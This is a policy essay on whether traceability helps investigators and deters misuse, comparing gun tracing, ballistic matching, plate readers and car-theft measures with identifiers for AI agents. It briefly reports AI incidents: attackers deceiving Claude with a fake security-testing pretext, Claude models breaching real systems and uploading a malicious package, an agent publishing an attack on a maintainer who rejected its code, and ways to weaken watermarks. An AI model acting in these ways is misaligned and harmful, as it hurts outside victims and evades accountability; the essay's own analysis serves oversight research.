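Gun makers also resisted microstamping. California passed a law in 2007 to require it, and the law took effect in 2013. Manufacturers responded by not introducing new semi-automatic pistol models in the state, and none had sold a compliant pistol when a federal judge blocked the requirement in 2023. California has since passed another law that could require microstamping from 2028.

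### Can investigators recognise an AI model?

AI models leave patterns in their outputs too. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) sent carefully chosen questions to language models and compared the answers. With as few as eight questions, they could identify with over 95% accuracy which of 42 model versions was answering.

This is impressive, but an investigator would face a harder task. There are far more than 42 candidates, since Hugging Face alone hosts more than a million models, many of them slight variations on one another. The agent may also be gone by the time anyone wants to question it, leaving only a brief order form or a list of the pages it opened. Even a correct answer would identify only the model, which might have millions of users. That is like learning that a gun was a 9mm Glock pistol, which describes nearly 12% of the crime guns traced in 2022 and 2023.

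Providers could instead add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the model's choice of words. Like microstamping, this works only if the maker cooperates. A user can often weaken the pattern by having another model rewrite the text, and someone who runs an open-weight model can turn the watermark off. A short purchase order may also have too few words to show a clear pattern.

Provider logs are more promising, because users can't delete the provider's copy. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can record what each account asked for at every step. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had detected attempts to break into about thirty organisations using its coding agent. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and banned the accounts. The attackers' use of the model unavoidably left a record at Anthropic, even though they didn't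 have to give their victims an identifier.

Providers have no logs for models that people run on their own machines, and they delete many of their other logs after a set period. In 2025, OpenAI's standard period for business customers' requests was 30 days, so the relevant logs could already be gone if a victim noticed a fraud after six weeks.

Recognising the model could still help investigators decide which provider to ask, much as the tracing centre starts with the maker's name on a gun. Before any government makes tracing to an account compulsory, a provider could test whether it works by taking a sample of orders and messages its own agents had sent, removing the account names, and seeing how often its staff could find the right account in the logs. This test might take only a few weeks, whereas Maryland spent fifteen years collecting cartridge cases before it gave up.

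## Does traceability help investigators solve cases?

Even if a provider's staff could match every suspicious order to the right account, they might not help solve many frauds. Police may already know who the customer is, or they may learn his name but be unable to prove he did anything wrong. Studies of guns and cars face the same difficulty. Researchers can easily count leads, meaning information that gives investigators somewhere to look next, but finding out what became of them is much harder. Most of these studies treat a case as solved, or cleared, once police arrest someone for it, even if prosecutors never bring a charge.

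*Evaluation of the Milwaukee Police Department's Crime Gun Intelligence Center* (Koper, Vovak and Cowell, 2019) describes a series of shootings that illustrates the difference. In April 2016 a witness saw people firing from a car in an alley and gave police its plate number. Police traced the plate to the home of a man they already suspected of another shooting and took him into custody, but released him because witnesses couldn't positively identify him. Four days later they caught him and four others after a carjacking and found a pistol nearby. Marks on cartridge cases linked the pistol to four earlier shootings, and he confessed. He also named his accomplices, but the charges against three of them failed because his word was the only evidence against them.

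The plate look-up had worked perfectly and had pointed to the right man, but it didn't solve the case.

### What a gun trace adds

In *Comprehensive Firearms Tracing* (2001), Cook and Braga wrote that when police trace a gun used in a murder, its first buyer may be a suspect or may help build a case against one. But police take most guns from people who were carrying or keeping them illegally, with no particular shooting to solve. Cook and Braga thought tracing those guns was unlikely to help with any one murder or assault. They still favoured tracing them all, mainly because the combined results could direct ATF towards particular dealers and traffickers.

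ATF followed guns beyond the first buyer only for especially important crimes, because interviewing one owner after another was expensive.

No published study appears to isolate the effect of a gun trace on whether police solve a case. Comparing traced and untraced cases would be misleading, because police can only trace a gun they have found, and they often find it with the suspect, which makes the case easier to solve with or without a trace. A fairer test would compare similar shootings where the buyer's name came back in three days with those where it took three weeks for reasons unrelated to the crime. ATF records when it received and answered each request, so the main work would be matching those records to police files.

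### The national ballistic network

There is better evidence on another way of linking guns to crimes, ATF's National Integrated Ballistic Information Network (NIBIN). It stores images of cartridge cases that police collect at shootings or produce by test-firing recovered guns, unlike the Maryland and New York databases, which covered new guns.

As in those databases, someone has to compare the software's best candidates by eye. A likely match gives detectives an immediate lead, and a firearms examiner can confirm it under a microscope if they need it as evidence in court.

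A ballistic match shows that the same gun was fired at two scenes. It doesn't require a serial number or a register, and it doesn't identify anyone. An agent identifier that isn't linked to a name could similarly show several shops that the same agent had cheated them.

King, Wells and colleagues (2013), in *Opening the Black Box of NIBIN*, asked detectives about 65 serious violent crimes in which the network had produced a confirmed match. The detectives said the match had helped them identify the suspect in 9.7% of cases and make an arrest in 1.6%, or about one case. They had already identified the suspect in half the cases and made an arrest in about a third.

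Most matches came too late. At the 19 sites where the researchers could measure the delay, the median time from crime to match was 101 days and the mean was 337. *Forensic Evidence and Criminal Investigations* (King, Campbell and colleagues, 2017), a later article on the same 65 investigations, adds that the match reports seldom contained much that detectives could use immediately. Detectives would learn that a second shooting involved the same gun, then have to find out who had investigated that shooting and what that person knew.

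### Faster matches in Milwaukee

ATF and local police set up Crime Gun Intelligence Centers to fix these problems. Their staff aim to collect every cartridge case, enter it into NIBIN within a day or two, trace recovered guns, and assign a team to the linked shootings. An officer told The Trace that they look for the gun fired most often in a short time, then work back to the person who fired it. Because a center does all of this together, an evaluation of one can't show how much the traces contributed.

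After Milwaukee's centre opened in 2014, the share of non-fatal shootings that police cleared rose from 27% that year to 42% in 2017 for those with a ballistic link to another crime. For shootings without a link, it fell from 34% to 31%. The increase for linked shootings isn't good evidence that the centre helped, because the clearance rate for all non-fatal shootings was 37% in 2013 and 34% in 2017. (These figures include attempted shootings, because the police records don't separate them.) There was no clear improvement for murders either.

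One explanation is that solving a case can create the link. Suppose police arrest a man for a shooting, test-fire his gun, and find that it also matches an earlier shooting. The later shooting now counts as a solved case with a ballistic link, although the link played no part in the arrest. As police test-fired more guns, more of their solved cases would have moved into the linked group, raising that group's clearance rate and lowering the other group's.

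Koper and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also point out that shootings were increasing, so detectives had more work, and keeping the clearance rate steady may have been an achievement. Leaving out cases that police cleared on the day of the shooting gives a fairer measure of detective work. By that measure, the overall rate rose from 22.6% in 2014 to 26.8% in 2017, but it had been 26.6% in 2013, before the centre opened.

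In some cases the ballistic link clearly mattered. Between September 2016 and January 2017, Milwaukee police answered three reports of gunfire and found no suspects or useful witnesses. During those months a man accidentally shot himself in the leg, and officers kept the cartridge case even though he had a permit and had committed no crime. The cartridge case matched all three incidents. Police arrested him and he confessed, though he pleaded guilty only to two counts of disorderly conduct while armed.

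Few arrests led to a conviction for a shooting. In a sample of 100 high-priority investigations with ballistic links, police arrested 138 people. Prosecutors charged 80 of them, and by the summer of 2019 courts had convicted 55. Only 17 of the convictions were for murder, attempted murder or a non-fatal shooting. When prosecutors dropped a case, it was usually for lack of evidence, sometimes because witnesses wouldn't cooperate. A ballistic match can't show who was holding the gun, and in one of the Milwaukee cases a single gun passed between at least three people in eleven months.

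### More arrests in Phoenix, but not clearly more convictions

*Evaluation of the Phoenix Crime Gun Intelligence Center* (Katz, Flippin and colleagues, 2021) compared the year before the centre opened in October 2017 with the two years after. Police cut the average time between a crime and the entry of its evidence into NIBIN, the national ballistics database, from 127 days to 27, and the number of leads rose from 175 to 461 a year. The table covers gun cases from incident to conviction.

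| | Ballistic link, year before | Ballistic link, second year | No link, year before | No link, second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 302 | 480 | 2,423 | 2,708 |
| Arrests | 62 (21%) | 170 (35%) | 1,176 (49%) | 1,384 (51%) |
| Cases charged | 38 | 70 | 754 | 687 |
| Convictions | 36 | 61 | 708 | 649 |
| Convictions per 100 incidents | 11.9 | 12.7 | 29.2 | 24.0 |

The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, which asks whether one group changed more than another over the same period. The odds of an arrest are the number of cases with an arrest divided by the number without. Over the two years after the centre opened, those odds were 2.01 times as high as before for linked cases and 1.14 times as high for the others:

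2.01 / 1.14 ≈ 1.76

The odds of an arrest grew 76% more for linked cases, a statistically significant difference. Charges and convictions did not improve significantly. Some cases were still open when the study ended, so the last conviction figures may be too low.

This is the most favourable result from any of the centres, but the two groups were very different. Many of the unlinked cases involved illegally carrying a gun, where police usually find the suspect and the gun at the same time. As in Milwaukee, some of the links may have resulted from arrests. By the second year, detectives had already identified a suspect by name in 55% of the cases where they received a ballistic lead, up from 25% before. Katz and colleagues suggest that staff were telling detectives about matches informally before the official notice arrived, which would make the leads look less useful than they were.

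Speed seemed to matter to the detectives. Leads they called helpful arrived a median of 22 days after the crime, compared with 345 days for those they called unhelpful.

Phoenix police also changed what share of recovered guns they traced. It fell from 46% to 17% in the centre's first year, then rose to 75% in its second. Over the same periods, the arrest rate in cases without a ballistic link went from 49% to 53% to 51%, so it didn't rise and fall with tracing. Too much else was changing for this to count as a test, but it is a rough hint that routine traces don't often lead to arrests.

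Results elsewhere are no stronger. The Lab @ DC, a research team in Washington's city government, compared a police district given extra staff and faster processing with a combination of other areas with similar crime trends. It found no measurable effect on gun-related arrests, although detectives considered the leads useful. In *Evaluation of the Kansas City Crime Gun Intelligence Center* (2020), detectives rated leads helpful in about 31% of murder cases and neutral in almost 58%. An Australian study, *Impact of ballistic evidence on criminal investigations*, is more positive. Investigators in two states described a significant number of cases, including cold cases, that had benefited from ballistic links. But the study relied on interviews, so it couldn't show how those cases would have ended without the links.

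Detroit's Crime Gun Intelligence Center increased its leads by 229%, from 1,921 in the 30 months before it opened to 6,313 in the 30 months after. *Evaluation of the Detroit Crime Gun Intelligence Center* (Rojek, De Biasi and McGarrell, 2022) couldn't measure the effect on arrests or prosecutions, because the pandemic closed the courts just after the centre became fully operational. The increase in leads therefore doesn't show that investigators solved more cases.

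### Detectives' time and ATF's capacity

Following up each lead may matter more than having many leads. Cook, Braga and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Gun Murders Have a Higher Clearance Rate Than Gunshot Assaults?*, found that Boston police cleared 43% of gun murders but only 19% of non-fatal shootings. The two kinds of case were very similar, since whether a victim dies can depend on where the bullet lands. According to a Manhattan Institute summary, the gap arose mainly because detectives kept working on murders after the first two days. Cook returned to the problem in the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Unsolved Shootings* (2026), which argues that police could do much more to solve non-fatal shootings.

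ATF's capacity has been under pressure since 2025. *The Trump Administration Is Making It Harder to Solve Gun Crimes*, by the gun-control group Giffords, says that the administration planned to eliminate nearly 1,500 ATF jobs and proposed cutting the agency's budget by $400 million. It also cites a CNN report that the government had moved most of ATF's special agents to immigration enforcement. According to Giffords, a non-urgent trace now takes nearly two weeks instead of the usual one, although ATF still answers most urgent requests quickly.

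Two weeks is slow, but slightly faster than the average trace in 2021. Giffords also says that research has "repeatedly shown" that police who regularly use tracing and NIBIN solve more gun crimes. That claim is stronger than the evaluations support. The Phoenix evaluation offers some support for ballistic matching, but the Washington study found no effect on arrests. The loss of agents may matter more than the slower traces, since agents are the ones who visit the first buyer.

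### Plate readers

A plate reader can alert police when a car they are looking for drives past, and it can store sightings for detectives to search later. The evidence for alerts is better. Police Chief Magazine's *Effectiveness of License Plate Readers for Patrol and Investigations* reports that readers have increased arrests and the recovery of stolen vehicles, but that their wider effect on investigations is unclear. Stolen cars are an especially easy case because the car itself is what police want to find.

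In the best-known randomised trial of plate readers, Cynthia Lum and colleagues (2011) randomly chose which crime hot spots in two neighbouring Virginia jurisdictions would get patrols with the devices. They found no clear effect on crime, but didn't test whether detectives solved more cases.

Koper and Lum (2019), in *The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations*, studied investigations in a city that installed nearly 100 fixed readers. They used survival analysis, which accounts for how long each case stays open and whether police close it. Police cleared more car thefts and robberies after the readers were installed, especially in areas with many of them. But the improvement was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for other factors, and they thought something else might explain part of it, particularly for car theft.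 They also thought police could get more from the readers by using them more consistently and placing them better.

By comparison, the largest American vendor, Flock Safety, claims in *How Many Crimes Do Automated License Plate Readers (ALPRs) Solve, Anyway?* that police solve 700,000 crimes a year using its cameras, or 10% of all reported crime in the United States. FBI figures for 2022 imply that American police cleared roughly 1.2 million violent and property crimes. If both numbers were right, Flock's cameras would have played a part in more than half of all solved crimes, even though many police agencies didn't have them at the time.

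The vendor, Flock Safety, based its figure on a survey of its own customers between April and June 2023. It combined their answers with FBI data and used regression to adjust for differences between police agencies. But a detective who looked at a camera image may count the case as solved with Flock even if a witness had already named the driver, and regression can't correct for that. Many departments couldn't check whether this had happened. Lum, Koper and colleagues (2019), in *The rapid diffusion of license plate readers in US law enforcement agencies*, found that officers largely decide for themselves when to use the readers, and that departments rarely track that use.

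Camera networks have grown a lot since Koper and Lum's study, and a city with a thousand cameras might get better results than one with a hundred. Police could find out with little effort by recording, before each search, whether they already had a suspect.

### Hit-and-run crashes

In a hit-and-run, the car almost always has a plate, and police could find its keeper in seconds if anyone had read it. Often nobody has, since the crash may happen at night and the best witness may be the person who was hit. Los Angeles officials said in 2015 that about 80% of the city's hit-and-run cases went unsolved. That figure includes many minor crashes that police had little time to investigate, so it doesn't show how often they find a driver who has killed someone.

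Denver tried sending the public descriptions of the car, including the plate number if police had it. Police reportedly made an arrest in about three quarters of the cases where they issued an alert. That rate is much higher than Los Angeles's, but Denver issued alerts only for serious crashes where police already had a useful description of the car, and those were the cases they were most likely to solve anyway.

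Police who find the car must also prove who drove it. If the keeper says that several relatives use it, police may have no one to charge, especially in a state that, unlike Britain, does not require keepers to name the driver.

A website's server can record every identifier an agent presents, whereas a witness to a crash may not remember the license plate. If the agent presents none, the server's records are about as useful as the account of a witness who remembers only a dark car.

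### How four AI incidents led to someone responsible

There are no clearance rates for AI agents, so the best evidence comes from individual cases.

Anthropic relied mostly on its own monitoring and records to investigate the espionage campaign it reported in November 2025. The company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent about ten days working out how far the campaign extended, warning affected organisations as it went. The attackers had persuaded Claude that they worked for a legitimate security company and were testing defences.

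Anthropic didn't publicly name any individuals in the Chinese state-sponsored group it blamed. Some outside researchers complained that its report contained too little technical detail to check the attribution. If the agents had carried identifiers, a victim who noticed the break-in before Anthropic did would have known to call the company. But the identifiers would still have led to the same accounts, and state-backed spies are unlikely to open accounts in their own names.

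Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The public learned that Anthropic was responsible because the company came forward, and its explanation of the models' behavior drew on evidence that the victims wouldn't have had.

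If the models' requests had carried an identifier, the victims could have known straight away whom to contact. But engineers who believe a test is sealed off from the internet have little reason to set up signatures for outside websites. A rule requiring agents to carry identifiers would have to cover test systems too, or it would miss accidents like these.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is harder to use as evidence. Hadfield and colleagues say that investigators were "eventually" able to trace the agents to OpenAI, but they don't say whether investigators used OpenAI's records, traces left on Hugging Face's computers or something else. The case does show that investigators can sometimes trace agents to a company without a general system of agent IDs.

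In February 2026, an agent had a stable public identity, but it didn't reveal who was responsible. The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project wanted a human to be involved. The agent then researched him and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

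The agent's actions were easy to link because anyone could see that the same account had submitted the code and promoted the post. Shambaugh didn't know who ran the agent, and he publicly asked the operator to get in touch. About a week later the operator did so anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment. According to Shambaugh, the operator had also switched between models from several companies, so no single provider could see everything the agent was doing.

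The explanation therefore came from an anonymous confession. A register linking the agent's account to its operator would have helped more here than in any of the other three cases. Without one, Shambaugh could have asked a court to order GitHub, which hosted the account, to hand over the account's email and internet addresses, but he would have had to sue over a blog post to find out whether they led to anyone.

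## Does traceability deter misuse?

If a register had linked MJ Rathbun's account to a name from the start, the operator might have supervised the agent more closely or never released it. Identifiers that deter misuse this way could be worth having even if they seldom help police solve a case. But they deter only people who believe an identifier makes them more likely to get caught.

Economists usually write the expected penalty as a product:

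expected penalty = p × q × S

Here p is the chance that investigators identify the offender, q is the chance that identification leads to a penalty, and S is the size of the penalty. Because the terms are multiplied, one very low term can make the product small even when the other two are high.

Suppose a man is deciding whether to have an agent buy €500 of goods with a stolen card number. (The figures here are invented.) He thinks if investigators identify him, he has a 25% chance of a penalty that would cost him €5,000. The chance that they identify him is the share of shops that record a valid identifier times the share of those identifiers that lead to the right person.

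| | Shops that record identifiers | Identifiers that lead to the right person | Chance of identification | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High coverage, strong binding | 90% | 80% | 72% | €900 |
| Low coverage | 30% | 80% | 24% | €300 |
| Weak binding | 90% | 20% | 18% | €225 |
| Low coverage and weak binding | 30% | 20% | 6% | €75 |

Only the top row has an expected penalty larger than the €500 he would gain. In the bottom row, the penalty would have to exceed €33,000 to deter him. Harsher penalties may also deter less than this arithmetic implies. Daniel Nagin, a criminologist, concluded in a 2013 review of the research that the chance of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment.

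The table overstates how much identifiers help, because it assumes that the man picks a shop at random. If he can tell which shops check identifiers, he will go to one that doesn't, and the identifier won't expose him. Investigators might also have found him without it. If delivery addresses already expose one such fraudster in ten, they expose more than the identifiers in the bottom row do.

### Marked car parts

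American law has tried to deter car theft with identifiers. By the 1970s many thieves were selling cars to chop shops, which take them apart and sell the pieces. A stolen door or bonnet had no number, so police who found one in a repair shop often couldn't show which car it came from. A 1984 Act required manufacturers to put identifying numbers on 14 parts of the most frequently stolen models. A 1992 Act extended this to half of the remaining models. Some models with factory-fitted anti-theft devices were exempt. *Major Legislations and Rulemaking Actions*, a history from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, describes the aim as reducing theft by helping police with tracing and recovery.

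*An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Automobile Parts Marking on Preventing Theft* (Rhodes, Johnston and McMullen, 1999), a study for the Justice Department, estimates that marking parts prevented between 33 and 158 thefts a year per 100,000 marked cars. Thefts of the models that officials had singled out fell from 800 or 900 per 100,000 cars in 1987 to about 600 in 1995. The rate for models that never had marked parts stayed close to 600 in the 1990s.

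Marking may not explain this apparent success. Thefts of the high-risk models had stopped rising before manufacturers marked any cars, and began to fall when only a small percentage had marks. Officials had also picked these models because their theft rates were unusually high, and such rates tend to fall back by themselves. The researchers knew which models had an exemption for an anti-theft device, but not which of the others had one, so better locks and alarms could account for some of the fall. The figure of 158 comes from a calculation that considered only the share of marked cars, and Rhodes and colleagues themselves didn't find it very compelling.

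A follow-up, Rhodes and Kling's *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Automobile Parts Marking and Anti-Theft Devices* (2003), had six more years of data and better information about anti-theft devices. Its summary gives one estimate of 138 to 207 fewer thefts per 100,000 cars and another of 220 to 300, while its conclusions give best estimates of 54 to 93. The spread suggests that the estimates depend heavily on the choice of statistical model.

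Marking is so cheap that even the lowest estimate would justify it. It costs about 50 cents per car per year, and Rhodes and Kling value a prevented theft at $6,000. Marking 100,000 cars therefore pays for itself if it prevents nine thefts a year:

100,000 × $0.50 = $50,000, and 9 × $6,000 = $54,000

Thieves might have switched to unmarked cars. Rhodes and Kling doubt that this happened on a large scale, partly because thefts of Cadillacs fell after manufacturers had marked only a few, when thieves could easily have taken unmarked ones instead. But with plenty of unmarked Cadillacs still available, thieves had little reason to stop stealing them, so something other than marking could equally have caused the early fall.

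The people who used the marks were also unsure whether they deterred theft. Nearly three quarters of 40 investigators from big cities and states said that the labels helped them arrest thieves and chop-shop owners, but the group was about evenly divided on whether labels deterred anyone. Their main complaint was that labels come off easily, which lowers p. Most of the parts had stickers that were supposed to leave a trace when removed, but skilled thieves reportedly learned to peel off the early version without leaving one. GAO's *Anti-Car Theft Act* (1996) also questioned whether local police had the resources to follow up on the parts they identified. A lack of resources would lower q.

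### Hidden trackers and advertised ones

LoJack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car. When the owner reports a theft, police switch the transmitter on remotely and follow its signal. They may find the thief or the chop shop along with the car, even though the signal doesn't reveal the thief's name. *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (NBER, 1997), a summary of research by the economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt, reports that police recovered 95% of stolen cars that had LoJack, compared with roughly 60% of stolen cars overall, and were three times as likely to make an arrest when the car had LoJack.

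Thieves couldn't see which cars had a LoJack transmitter, so every car in the area became riskier to steal. Ayres and Levitt estimated that in central cities, every three transmitters prevented one theft a year. Buyers and their insurers got less than 10% of the total benefit, and the rest went mostly to other owners whose cars weren't stolen.

That is a surprisingly large effect. At most about 2% of cars in the areas studied had LoJack. In a central city with 100,000 cars, 2,000 transmitters would have prevented about 670 thefts a year. That is more than the total thefts per 100,000 cars for unmarked models in the parts-marking data. The estimate isn't impossible, because thieves were much more active in city centres than elsewhere. One tracked car can also lead police to a chop shop that handles dozens of others, and LoJack helped police in Los Angeles break up 53 of these shops.

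In Mexico, Ford fitted the same device to certain new models in four states and advertised which models had it, so thieves could avoid them. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) used insurers' records to compare thefts before and after the programme began. The risk of theft fell by 48% for the protected cars, or about 119 fewer thefts a year. In states without the programme, thieves stole about 22 more cars a year, mostly of the same Ford models, which offset roughly 18% of the reduction.

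The size of this displacement is uncertain. An earlier draft of the study, Gonzalez-Navarro's *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (2008), reports that thefts in neighbouring states replaced most of those prevented. The published study also has no unaffected cars for comparison, because the programme could affect thefts everywhere. It relies on the assumption that theft would otherwise have followed each state's existing trend.

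The draft includes a useful model of a thief's choice. A thief steals a car if

B × (1 − P) − J × P ≥ C

where B is what a chop shop pays for the car, P is the chance that police recover it first and jail the thief, J is what jail costs the thief, and C is the cost of the theft itself. The lowest payment the thief will accept is therefore

(C + J × P) / (1 − P)

To use invented numbers again, suppose C is $100 and J is $10,000. If P is 5%, the thief will steal the car for about $630. If a tracker raises P to 30%, he will want about $4,430, which may be more than the chop shop can pay and still make a profit.

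A tracker makes a thief more likely to go to jail and also helps recover the car before he is paid. A gun's serial number does only the first, and usually long after the crime. Traces of AI agents would deter fraud better if they were fast enough for a shop to stop a parcel or a bank to hold a payment. The comparison between the two countries also suggests keeping some checks secret. A shop has to tell agents that it wants an identifier, but it needn't reveal which orders its staff will investigate before they ship.

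### Immobilisers

An engine immobiliser stops thieves from hot-wiring a car by blocking its electrical circuits unless the right key is in the ignition. It doesn't identify anyone, and it works even if police never investigate. The European Union required one in every new car from October 1998.

This rule gave researchers a much better test than parts marking had. American officials chose which cars to mark based on how often thieves stole them, whereas the European rule depended only on when a car was built. The share of new Dutch cars with an immobiliser rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998, much faster than other security features spread. Researchers could therefore compare cars of the same model built before and after the change.

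Van Ours and Vollaard (2016), in *The engine immobiliser*, estimated that immobilisers reduced car theft by 40%, after subtracting the extra thefts of cars without them. Preventing one theft took 34 immobilisers at €50 each, or €1,700. In an earlier draft, *The Engine Immobilizer* (2013), they estimated a 50% reduction. They found that many thieves turned to older cars during the first ten years, but found no sign of a shift to motorcycles. After about ten years, some thieves learned to reprogram a car's electronics and start it without the original key, although this took more skill than hot-wiring.

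Parts marking may still cost less than immobilisers per theft prevented. At 50 cents a car, the estimate of 54 to 93 fewer thefts per 100,000 cars works out at about $540 to $930 per theft. But marking may not have prevented any of those thefts, and immobilisers prevented far more. A government with money for only one measure would do better to choose the immobiliser.

For an AI agent, the closest equivalent is a limit it can't get around, such as a payment card that declines anything over €900. With that card, the agent that spent €1,400 on a trip couldn't have completed the purchase, and nobody would have needed to trace it.

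### Registering guns and licensing their owners

Registration records who owns each gun, while licensing decides who may own one, usually after a background check. Governments often introduce the two together, so it is hard to separate their effects. Licensing can prevent a shooting by keeping a gun from someone dangerous. Registration mostly has to work by deterrence, for example by discouraging an owner from lending a gun to a friend with a criminal record.

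RAND, an American research organisation, reviews studies of gun laws and rates the evidence for each effect. Its *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) found inconclusive evidence on laws that require people to report, record or register gun sales. The higher ratings are limited, moderate and supportive, and few laws get any of them, according to The Trace (2024).

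The evidence is better for laws that control who gets a gun than for registration. In January, RAND (2026) announced the fifth and final scheduled edition of its review, which covers 207 studies, up from 67 in the first. RAND reported more confidence that permit-to-purchase laws, a form of licensing, may reduce homicides, but announced no similar progress on registration. Napoletano's *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (2026) gives RAND's new rating of the evidence for permit laws as "limited", and its rating for dealer background checks as "moderate" for gun homicides.

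Registration may still work despite the inconclusive rating. RAND's *Improving Gun Policy Science* attributes the lack of evidence to the difficulty of the research and to decades of low federal funding. Few American states have ever registered ordinary rifles and shotguns, so researchers have had little to compare.

### Canada's long-gun registry

Canada is the main natural experiment because it registered rifles and shotguns nationally and then stopped. It had registered handguns since 1934. In 1995, six years after a man with a rifle murdered 14 women at a Montreal engineering school, Parliament passed the Firearms Act. The Act required gun owners to have a licence by 2001 and to register their rifles and shotguns by 2003. Supporters expected registration to help police trace guns and take them from people banned by a court from possessing them. They also hoped owners would store guns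 more carefully and stop selling them to unlicensed buyers.

The government told Parliament in 1995 that the programme would cost about 119 million Canadian dollars and that fees would cover all but 2 million. In 2002 the Auditor General reported that the cost would pass 1 billion dollars by 2005 and that fees would bring in only about 140 million. A later audit put the net cost up to March 2005 at 946 million.

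The billion dollars that critics often give as the price of the long-gun registry also paid for licensing and for the computer systems that both parts used. Once the system was running, the federal police estimated that dropping long-gun registration would save only a few million dollars a year. Most of the money went to enrolling millions of owners and guns, and much less to keeping the records. A government that plans to register agents should also expect to spend most of the money on enrollment if it has to verify the identity of every principal.

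Researchers disagree about whether the Act reduced killings. Etienne Blais and co-authors (2011) compared Canadian provinces between 1974 and 2006 and linked the Act with a fall of roughly 5% to 10% in gun homicides, depending on the province. Caillin Langmann (2012) analysed homicides from 1974 to 2008 with three statistical methods and found no benefit from the Act, from licensing in 2001 or from the registration deadline in 2003.

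These results differ partly because gun homicides had been falling since the 1970s. Each study had to estimate how far they would have fallen without the Act, and a small change in that estimate can create or remove an effect of 5%. The studies used different statistical models and controlled for different factors, such as unemployment and the age of the population. The choice of start date also affects the results, because the Act was passed in 1995 but took eight years to come fully into force.

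Langmann's result is more relevant to registration because he tested the 2003 deadline separately. Blais and his co-authors measured the whole Act, so licensing could explain any fall they found. But Langmann could easily have missed a small effect. Canada had about 160 gun homicides in 2003 and more than 220 in 2005. A 5% reduction would be around ten deaths a year, which is hard to detect when the count changes that much.

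This registry also seems unlikely to have deterred many killings. Many killings with rifles and shotguns happen at home, between people who know each other, and police usually learn quickly who fired. The chance of identification in these cases is already close to 100%, so registration can hardly raise it. The registry might still have deterred careless storage or illegal sales, but homicide figures are a poor measure of either.

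Canada's Parliament ended long-gun registration in 2012 and ordered the records destroyed, but it still required owners to have a licence. Since only registration changed, this should be the cleanest test of its effect. Gun homicides fell in 2013 and then rose for several years, but part of the rise came from gang violence with handguns, which owners still had to register. The national totals therefore don't show whether long-gun registration deterred misuse. A better study would track what registration was most likely to affect, such as how often police found rifles with unlicensed people.

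### Who would an agent's identifier deter?

Nobody appears to have measured whether identifiers reduce the misuse of AI agents. Simply comparing agents that sign their requests with those that don't would be misleading, because companies that already behave well are likely to sign first. Their agents would cause less trouble even if signing changed nobody's behaviour.

Careless operators are the easiest to deter. They aren't planning a crime, so they have little reason to use a false name or look for a provider that doesn't check identities. An operator who knows they will be billed for every complaint may set a spending limit or test the agent before leaving it running unattended overnight.

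Speed cameras are an encouraging precedent, since authorities use the number plate to fine ordinary vehicle keepers. A 2010 Cochrane review by Cecilia Wilson and co-authors covered 35 studies and found that the share of drivers speeding fell by 14% to 65%, and crashes near the cameras by 8% to 49%. Many of the studies were weak, and authorities often put cameras where crashes had been unusually common, so some of the improvement would have happened anyway. But every study found an improvement. The fines are small, but the camera detects nearly every offence it is set up to catch, and the plate usually identifies someone who has to respond.

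An agent's identifier can show whose agent placed an order, but someone still has to notice that the order was wrong. Spam and overspending are easy to notice, whereas a customer may never find out that an agent leaked confidential data. Identifiers should therefore deter carelessness best when the victim notices the damage quickly.

Professional criminals can lower each term in the formula. They can lower p by using a stolen identifier or by choosing shops that don't ask for one. If they live in a country that won't prosecute them, q is close to zero. The state-backed group behind the 2025 espionage campaign lost its accounts with Anthropic, but that is a small penalty for a government.

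A registry can cancel a criminal's identifier without finding the criminal. The penalty is then the money and effort needed to get a new one, which is almost nothing if registration is free and automatic. If each identity needs its own security key, as in Drake's design, and a key costs €40, a fraudster who loses an identifier after every €30 theft will soon give up, but one who steals €500 at a time will keep buying keys.

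Whether the agent itself could respond to the threat of a penalty is a separate question that depends on what a penalty for software would be.

A large online marketplace could test fairly cheaply how traceability affects operators. It could require a randomly chosen half of new agents to show an identifier linked to a verified person, then compare how often customers or card companies dispute each group's orders. If 1% of orders normally lead to a dispute, the test would need about 35,000 orders in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 0.8%, and more if a few busy agents placed most of the orders. The marketplace should also count the agents that leave when asked for an identifier, and other shops would have to share their own dispute figures. Otherwise, a fall in disputes might only mean that fraudsters had moved elsewhere, as some of Mexico's car thieves did.

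## Can traces change how dealers and AI providers behave?

A marketplace that ran this test could also count how many disputed orders came from each company's agents. If half came from one small platform, the marketplace could press that platform to screen its customers, even if nobody found the fraudsters. ATF and researchers have used gun traces this way since the 1990s. A single trace may end with a buyer who sold the gun years ago, but thousands of traces show which shops the guns came from.

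This second use also works with less complete records. ATF's *Commerce in Firearms in the United States* (2000) reports that traces identified the first retail dealer for about 60% of requests, but the buyer for only about 40%.

### A few dealers and most of the traces

In 1998, ATF linked 55,990 traces to dealers who were still in business. Of these 83,272 dealers, 1,020 (1.2%) accounted for 57.4% of the traces, and nearly 86% had none. The 57.4% figure excludes failed traces and guns from shops that had closed, although people often quote it as a share of all traced guns.

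The gun lobby replied that busy shops naturally have more traces. *Risk factors among handgun retailers for frequent and disproportionate sales of guns* (Wintemute, Cook and Wright, 2005) tested this in California, where the state keeps records of handgun sales. It studied the 421 shops that sold at least 100 handguns a year. These shops were 11.7% of the state's handgun retailers, but they made 81.5% of sales and sold 85.5% of the handguns that police later traced in connection with violent or gun-related crimes. For this group as a whole, sales volume explains nearly all of the concentration of traces.

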